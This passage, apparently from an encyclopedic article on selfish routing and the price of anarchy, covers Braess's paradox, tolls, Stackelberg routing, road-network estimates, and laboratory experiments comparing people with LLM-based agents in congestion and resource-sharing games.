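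The proof builds Braess's network around a problem known to be hard. Given four nodes s₁, t₁, s₂ and t₂ in a network of one-way links, the problem is to decide whether there are routes from s₁ to t₁ and from s₂ to t₂ that share no node. The proof gives all these links zero travel time. It then adds an origin with a long link to s₁ and a narrow one to s₂, and a destination with a narrow link from t₁ and a long one from t₂.

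If the two separate routes exist, closing all the other links leaves Braess's original network, and everyone takes 3/2 hours. If they don't exist, any two such routes meet at some node. Drivers can cross over there to use both narrow links, so the trip takes at least 2 hours no matter which links one closes. An algorithm that always came within a factor below 4/3 of the best choice would distinguish 3/2 from 2, and so would solve the hard problem.

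For arbitrary latencies and an even number n of nodes, the corresponding factor is n/2, and again no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than keeping all the links does. Detecting whether a network suffers from the paradox is also hard, even in its most severe form. These are worst-case results, so some methods may still work well on ordinary road networks.

### Roughgarden's book

The hardness result dates from Roughgarden's doctoral thesis, *Selfish Routing* (2002), written at Cornell under Tardos. Roughgarden first bounds the loss from selfish behaviour and then looks for ways of "coping with selfishness". MIT Press published an expanded and revised version in 2005 as *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*.

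The book has three parts. The first introduces the model and the examples of Pigou and Braess, the second proves the bounds on the price of anarchy and extends them to other models, and the third covers Braess's paradox and central control of part of the traffic. The book combines results from separate papers with some that are newer than the thesis, including the limit of k + 1 on the effect of closing k links, which Lin, Roughgarden and Tardos published in 2004. Roughgarden's 2007 survey outlines the proof of this limit and refers to the book for the details.

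Art Sedighi reviewed Roughgarden's book for the Mathematical Association of America in August 2005 and highly recommended it to computer scientists interested in networks. However, he described the price of anarchy as the loss from departing from equilibrium, which reverses the central idea. In his endorsement on the cover, Papadimitriou says that nothing illustrates the new meeting of algorithms and game theory better than the thesis behind the book. A paperback edition came out in September 2023.

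### Routing part of the traffic centrally

The book's last chapter is about what a planner can achieve by controlling only some of the traffic. The planner routes a share α, and the remaining drivers then choose their routes selfishly. This is called Stackelberg routing, after a type of game in which one player moves first.

In Pigou's example, the planner should send its share along the long road, as long as α is at most 1/2. All the other drivers stay on the narrow road, which now takes 1 − α hours, so the total latency is

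α · 1 + (1 − α)² = 1 − α + α².

Controlling a tenth of the drivers lowers the total travel time from 1 to 0.91, and controlling half of them lowers it to the optimum of 3/4.

For networks of parallel links, Roughgarden found a strategy that keeps total latency to at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum if latencies are linear, and at most 1/α times for any latencies. The strategy first fills the links that are slowest in the optimal flow, since selfish drivers are the least likely to use them.

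No strategy can improve on the factor of 1/α in general. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes (x/(1 − α))ᵖ hours. The selfish drivers alone are then enough to slow it to an hour, so the total is at least 1 wherever the planner sends the others. The optimum diverts slightly more than a fraction α of the traffic to the long road, and its total approaches α as p grows. On more complicated networks, the 1/α guarantee can fail even with one origin and one destination, and Roughgarden reports that no useful bound exists for networks with several origins and destinations.

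### Tolls

A toll can make drivers take account of the delay they cause to others. Pigou proposed charging each driver on a link exactly this amount, which is x · ℓ′(x) at the optimal traffic x. Drivers who minimise travel time plus toll then choose the routes that add least to total travel time, so the optimal flow becomes an equilibrium. The argument assumes that all drivers value time equally, which allows the toll to be expressed in hours.

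On Pigou's roads, where the optimum splits the traffic evenly, the toll is 0 on the long road and 1/2 on the narrow one. Drivers on the narrow road then travel for half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half hour, while those on the long road travel for an hour and pay nothing, so nobody gains by switching. Total travel time falls from 1 to 3/4, but time plus toll is still 1 for every driver. The whole gain is the toll revenue, 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. If the authority returns it in equal shares to all drivers, whichever road they take, each driver's net cost is 3/4.

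Cole and colleagues proved that this holds beyond Pigou's example. In any network with linear latencies and a single origin and destination, marginal-cost tolls never reduce drivers' time plus toll. This follows from the relation used in the halving argument for the 4/3 bound, that a link's marginal cost (here its time plus toll) equals its travel time with twice the traffic. Each driver's time plus toll therefore equals the equilibrium travel time in the same network with no tolls and twice the traffic, and adding traffic never shortens the equilibrium travel time.

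When drivers don't get the toll revenue back, other tolls can leave them better off than marginal-cost tolls do. In Braess's network, marginal-cost tolls of 1/2 on each narrow link cut travel time to 3/2 hours, but every driver also pays 1/2, so the full cost is still 2. A toll of 1/2 on the free link instead keeps all drivers off it, so they travel for 3/2 hours and pay nothing.

Such a toll works by closing the link, and with linear latencies, tolls cannot reduce time plus toll by more than closing links can. With steeper latencies, tolls can do far better than closures in some networks. Finding the best tolls is as hard as finding the best links to close, and even with linear latencies, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 4/3 unless P = NP.

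The charge can also be optional. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, study networks in which drivers may pay on each link to go ahead of those who don't. With linear latencies, a fee equal to the marginal delay leads to the optimal flow. In the equilibrium they construct, everybody pays, because the added delay of waiting behind all the priority traffic equals the fee. If the fee has to be the same on every link, the price of anarchy can remain arbitrarily close to 4/3 even at the best fee.

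### Drivers who accept slightly slower routes

A navigation app may be able to reduce travel times without tolls if its users don't insist on the fastest route. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) compares the Nash flow with the flows that can arise when drivers tolerate routes that take up to 1 + ε times as long as the fastest.

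When ten copies of Pigou's network are joined in a row, everybody in the Nash flow uses the narrow road at every stage, and the trip takes 10 hours. Suppose the app instead divides the drivers into ten equal groups and sends each group along the long road at a different stage. Every narrow road then carries 0.9 units, so each driver travels for 9 · 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. The fastest available route, which uses only narrow roads, takes 9 hours. Each driver's trip therefore takes about 1% longer than the fastest route but 9% less time than in the Nash flow.

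This is the same kind of turn-taking that failed at the two beaches, where a visitor who broke the arrangement could reduce their cost from 3½ to 2. Over ten stages, a driver gains much less by breaking it, because the long road is 11% slower than the narrow one at its stage but adds only about 1% to the whole trip. On a single copy of Pigou's network, a tolerance of 1% saves only about 1%.

The ten copies form a series-parallel network, so such networks permit large savings if their routes are long. For routes of a given length, however, they permit less than other networks do. When an app moves traffic off one of several parallel parts, the traffic has to go to another, so at least one part carries as much as before and cannot have become much faster. Drivers there accept their route only if no alternative is much faster, so the other parts cannot have become much faster either. Cheng and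 Jiang apply this step throughout the network to show that the fastest route shortens by at most a factor of 1 + hε, where h is the largest number of links on a route. The argument fails for networks with cross-links like Braess's, because they do not divide into parallel parts.

With linear latencies, a tolerance ε of 1% and at most three links per route, their formulas limit the saving to about 2.8% on series-parallel networks and 8.6% on networks in general. When ε is small, the series-parallel limit shrinks in proportion to ε, but the general limit shrinks only in proportion to √ε. Larger relatives of Braess's network, whose routes still have at most three links, reach the general limit at a series of ever smaller tolerances.

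Tolerance can also raise total latency if nobody steers the drivers well. With the same 1% tolerance, drivers may settle into a flow with a total latency up to 11% above that of the Nash flow on a general network, but at most 1% above it on a series-parallel network.

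## What has been measured on roads, with people and with AI agents

### Estimates for road networks

Worst-case bounds may be a poor guide to real networks. Road engineers often model the travel time on a link as a constant plus a term proportional to the fourth power of the traffic. With travel times of this form, the price of anarchy can reach 2.15, but in a real city it may be much lower.

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, made an early estimate by simulation. They took the principal roads of Boston and Cambridge from Google Maps, a network of 246 one-way links, and assumed that delays grow with the tenth power of traffic. They computed the Nash flow and the optimum for vehicles travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The price of anarchy peaked at about 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. Similar simulations gave up to 1.24 in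 London and 1.28 in New York. All three values are below 3.51, the worst case for tenth-power latencies. The simulations also showed Braess's paradox in each city, where closing any one of certain links shortened the average trip. There were six such links in Boston, seven in London and twelve in New York.

All the vehicles in these simulations share one origin and one destination, unlike city traffic. In *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) found much smaller losses on five benchmark networks with trips between many places. The ratio was 1.01 in Anaheim, 1.02 in Barcelona, 1.03 in Berlin and Eastern Massachusetts, and 1.04 in Sioux Falls.

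These are simulations too, since the model generates the drivers' routes. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in a paper also called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, stayed closer to observation by inferring trips and drivers' preferences from traffic data for Eastern Massachusetts. They still had to calculate the optimum, because no city routes all its traffic centrally.

In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used data from sensors carried by tens of thousands of students in Singapore. They divided the total recorded time of the students' morning trips to school by the total time Google's directions service gave for the same trips. The ratio was 1.11 with Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.22 with its times for light traffic. For students on public transport it was about 1, and for those in cars it was 1.40 with the heavy-traffic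 times and 1.94 with the light-traffic times.

Monnot and colleagues call this ratio the empirical price of anarchy, but it measures something different from the price of anarchy. In the Nash flow on Pigou's roads, every trip takes an hour, and a directions service would also quote an hour because no faster route exists in that traffic. The ratio would be 1, although the price of anarchy is 4/3. The heavy-traffic figure therefore mostly reflects how far travellers are from their own fastest routes. The light-traffic figure is more informative, because trips on nearly empty roads are at least as fast as trips at the optimum. For this reason, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) treats the Singapore result as an upper estimate of the true ratio, but the estimate for cars alone is 1.94, which leaves a wide range of possible values.

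The Singapore data are better evidence on whether travellers are near an equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same means of transport. Students slower than the fastest in their group took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer. Among students who always used the same means of transport, about 94% also kept to the same route. Route choices were stable, as in a Nash flow, but many students could apparently have made the trip faster.

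### How the ratio depends on the amount of traffic

A network's price of anarchy depends on how much traffic it carries. Suppose that r units of traffic use Pigou's two roads. When r is at most 1/2, selfish drivers and the planner both use only the narrow road, so selfish routing does no harm. Above 1/2, the planner keeps half a unit on the narrow road and sends the rest along the long one, for a total travel time of r − 1/4. Selfish drivers all stay on the narrow road until r reaches 1, for a total travel time of r². Any further drivers take the long road, and the total is r.

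| Traffic r | Total at the Nash flow | Total at the optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 9.75 | 1.03 |

Beyond r = 1 the loss stays at 1/4 while the total keeps growing, so the ratio falls back towards 1.

Youn and colleagues explain why larger networks behave similarly. When each link has latency ax + b, the planner minimises the sum of ax² + bx over all links, while the Nash flow minimises the sum of ½ax² + bx. In very light traffic, the squared terms are negligible and the two sums are nearly equal. In very heavy traffic, the squared terms dominate, so the second sum is about half the first and nearly the same flow minimises both. The loss is largest in intermediate traffic, where the squared and linear terms are similar in size.

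This pattern does not hold for all latencies. *When is selfish routing bad?* gives an example with parallel roads in which the ratio oscillates between two values above 1, however heavy the traffic gets. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) cites a proof that on parallel roads the ratio tends to 1 in heavy traffic if the latencies are "regularly varying", a condition that polynomials meet.

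Between the extremes, the ratio can rise and fall several times, with kinks where drivers start or stop using a route. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove that with linear latencies, drivers make each switch at exactly twice the demand at which the planner makes it. On Pigou's roads, the planner starts using the long road at r = 1/2 and the drivers at r = 1. On the Sioux Falls network with linear latencies, Wang and colleagues scaled all the trips up together and found that the planner made 247 switches and the drivers matched each one at twice the demand. They also prove that the ratio is highest at a demand where the drivers' set of routes changes.

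In one of their examples, minimizing total travel time makes some trips longer. Three towns A, B and C have a link from A to B and another from B to C, each of which takes x minutes with x units of traffic, and a direct link from A to C that takes 90 + x minutes. Thirty units travel from A to B, thirty from B to C and fifteen from A to C. In equilibrium all fifteen go through B, which takes 45 + 45 = 90 minutes, the same as the empty direct link. But they slow the other sixty units from 30 minutes to 45. The planner sends the fifteen along the direct link, which cuts total travel time from 4,050 to 3,375, a ratio of 6/5, but lengthens the fifteen units' trips from 90 minutes to 105.

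Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar effect in Barcelona, where 17.5% of origin-destination pairs have longer average trips at the optimum than in equilibrium. They propose that drivers take turns on the slower routes. This evens out travel times among drivers who make the same trip (after a median of 11 days in Barcelona), but it does not shorten the average trip for pairs that are slower at the optimum.

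The low ratios measured so far are consistent with the theory, since the bounds are upper limits and don't predict the ratio in a typical city. They are most useful when nobody knows the demand or the layout. Measuring the share of travel time caused by congestion can lower them considerably. As with linear latencies, the overcharge in the short proof comes only from congestion, and with fourth-power latencies it is at most 53.5% of the travel time that congestion adds. If congestion accounts for a tenth of all travel time in the Nash flow, the ratio is therefore at most 1/(1 − 0.0535), or about 1.06, instead of 2.15.

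### Comparing the costs of different travellers

All these estimates add up everybody's hours as if they were interchangeable. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, point out that the ratio then depends on modelling choices that have no effect on behaviour. Suppose all of Pigou's drivers need an hour to reach the fork between the two roads. They choose as before and still waste a quarter of an hour on average, but the average trip now takes 2 hours, compared with 1¾ hours at the optimum, so the ratio drops from 4/3 to 8/7. Similarly, expressing one group's costs in different units changes its weight in the sum without changing its choices.

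Shilov and colleagues propose measuring each traveller's saving relative to the cost at which that traveller would stay at home. If travellers' units are not comparable, the researchers multiply the savings instead of adding them. Rescaling one person's savings then changes the product by the same factor at the equilibrium and at the optimum, so the ratio between the two stays the same. In their case study of Zurich, efficiency estimates for the same tolls differed substantially depending on how far they treated travellers' costs as comparable.

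Under the proposal, the result depends instead on the stay-at-home threshold. If Pigou's drivers would stay at home once the trip takes 2 hours, the average saving is 1 hour in equilibrium and 1¼ hours at the optimum, a ratio of 1.25. With a threshold of 1½ hours, the savings are ½ hour and ¾ hour, and the ratio is 1.5.

### Braess's paradox in the laboratory

Experimenters can add a road and leave everything else the same, which is not possible in a city. Rapoport and colleagues did this in 2009 with 18 people on Braess's network. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) describe and reuse the design in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. Each person on a narrow link paid 10 points for every person using it, while a long link cost a fixed 210. The participants chose routes for 40 rounds without a free bridge and 40 rounds with one. Without the bridge, the equilibrium has nine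 people on each route, at a cost of 90 + 210 = 300 each. With the bridge, the route over it is never worse than the others, and in the only equilibrium without random choice all 18 people take it, at a cost of 180 + 180 = 360 each.

People came close to both predictions. Without the bridge, they divided almost exactly in half on average. When it was available, an average of 14.8 out of 18 crossed it, which is enough to make everybody worse off. If 15 people use the bridge and the other three split two and one, each of the 15 has a cost of 330 and the others have costs of 370 or 380. A planner would send only two to four people over the bridge, for an average cost of about 298, so the price of anarchy of this game is about 1.21.

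Goodyear and colleagues gave the same game to 18 agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt had to describe the earlier rounds. The researchers compared eight ways of describing them. An average of 4.7 agents took the bridge when each received the full transcript, including its own payoffs and everyone's routes. The average was 17.7 when each received a short summary of its own routes and its regret, meaning how much better its best option would have been in each round.

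Without the bridge, the agents averaged about nine per route under every description, but the split swung widely from round to round. With full transcripts, the less crowded route typically attracted only about 15% of the agents, compared with roughly 40% with summaries and 50% in equilibrium. With the bridge, the summaries that brought agents closer to equilibrium generally left them worse off, because the equilibrium itself is bad. These results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so they are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

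### Fifty agents and two identical roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested newer models in a game with no bad equilibrium. Each of two identical roads takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. The drivers were 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent chose a road every day for 60 days and could see its own last five trips. The researchers varied only the daily message sent to all agents, and did ten runs per message.

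| Daily message | Average travel time (minutes) | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost everyone switches roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | Smaller swings |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 | Close to an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers would see it and switch to that road | 95 | About 96% stay on the same road |

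Adding one sentence raised the average trip from 64 to 95 minutes. The agents avoided the recommended road, apparently because they expected others to crowd it, so it stayed almost empty and the next day's message recommended it again. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road takes 95 minutes to arrive and could cut that to 26 by switching. Hardly any switched, and all ten populations still showed this pattern when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

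The warning shortened the average trip when only a few agents received it. When agents saw only yesterday's travel times, about 70% of them chose the less crowded road, which is too many, and a few warned agents offset this. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when nobody got the warning, 65 when five agents got it in place of the travel times, and 95 when all did.

The effect also weakened in several other variants. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the average from 95 to 86 minutes. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes, and no population got stuck on one road. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, warned agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes. But reasoning does not reliably prevent the problem, since the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck at about 92 minutes with the tip alone.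 The prompts may also have encouraged the problem, because they told agents with every message to consider how others might react.

People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants and put them in twelve groups of 20. Six groups received the travel times, and the other six received the tip with the warning. Both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced, whereas nearly all the warned agents avoided it. Another 240 people played in mixed groups, in which everyone received the tip and the warning.

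| Agents in a group of 20 | Group average (minutes) | People's average | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

Groups of 20 agents with no people averaged about 96 minutes. In the mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents left empty. With 15 agents, people chose it 91% of the time, but five people cannot fill half the capacity.

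### A large loss with a price of anarchy of 1

An even split is both the optimum of this game and its only equilibrium without random choice, so the price of anarchy is 1. If every agent tosses a fair coin, the expected time is still only 60.8 minutes. The warned agents took about 1.6 times as long as at the optimum, which doesn't contradict any bound on equilibria because they were not at an equilibrium.

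The extension of the bounds to learning agents doesn't cover these agents either. It requires each agent's regret to shrink towards zero, and in this game meeting that condition would prevent almost the whole loss. The travel times on the two roads always add up to 120 minutes. An agent that switches adds 1.6 minutes to the road it joins, so its own time and the time it would have had on the other road add up to 121.6. Over many days, staying on the better of the two roads would therefore have averaged at most 60.8 minutes, and an agent whose regret shrinks to zero does at least as well in the long run. The warned agents on the crowded road had a regret of almost 70 minutes a day, and it didn't shrink over 100 days. The agents without any message didn't learn either. They switched along with the crowd and averaged 96 minutes, although staying on either road would have taken about 61.

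A follow-up with newer models, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), found a related failure. In one test, nine agents with jobs left chose between two servers, one able to process six jobs and the other two. After a message that the larger server was working again, all nine agents, based on Claude Haiku 5.5, chose it, so three jobs failed and the smaller server stood idle. If one agent had switched to the smaller server, it would have been certain of success instead of having a 2/3 chance. All five models in the study left some capacity unused after such a message. Like the coin-tossing agents in the 1999 model, these agents had no way to agree on which of them would use each server. Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread the requests and increased the number of completed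 jobs for two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares separate agents with central control in more realistic tasks. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. When each researcher had their own Claude Opus 5 agent and the agents could message one another, the agents achieved 30% of the best possible value. A single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%.

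The ratio of these two figures is not a price of anarchy, because the single agent was far from the optimum and nothing indicates that the separate agents had reached an equilibrium. Many of the separate agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another task, which was to book urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, teams of separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Three added instructions, including one to book each patient before ending the call, raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%, although each agent still served only its own patient.
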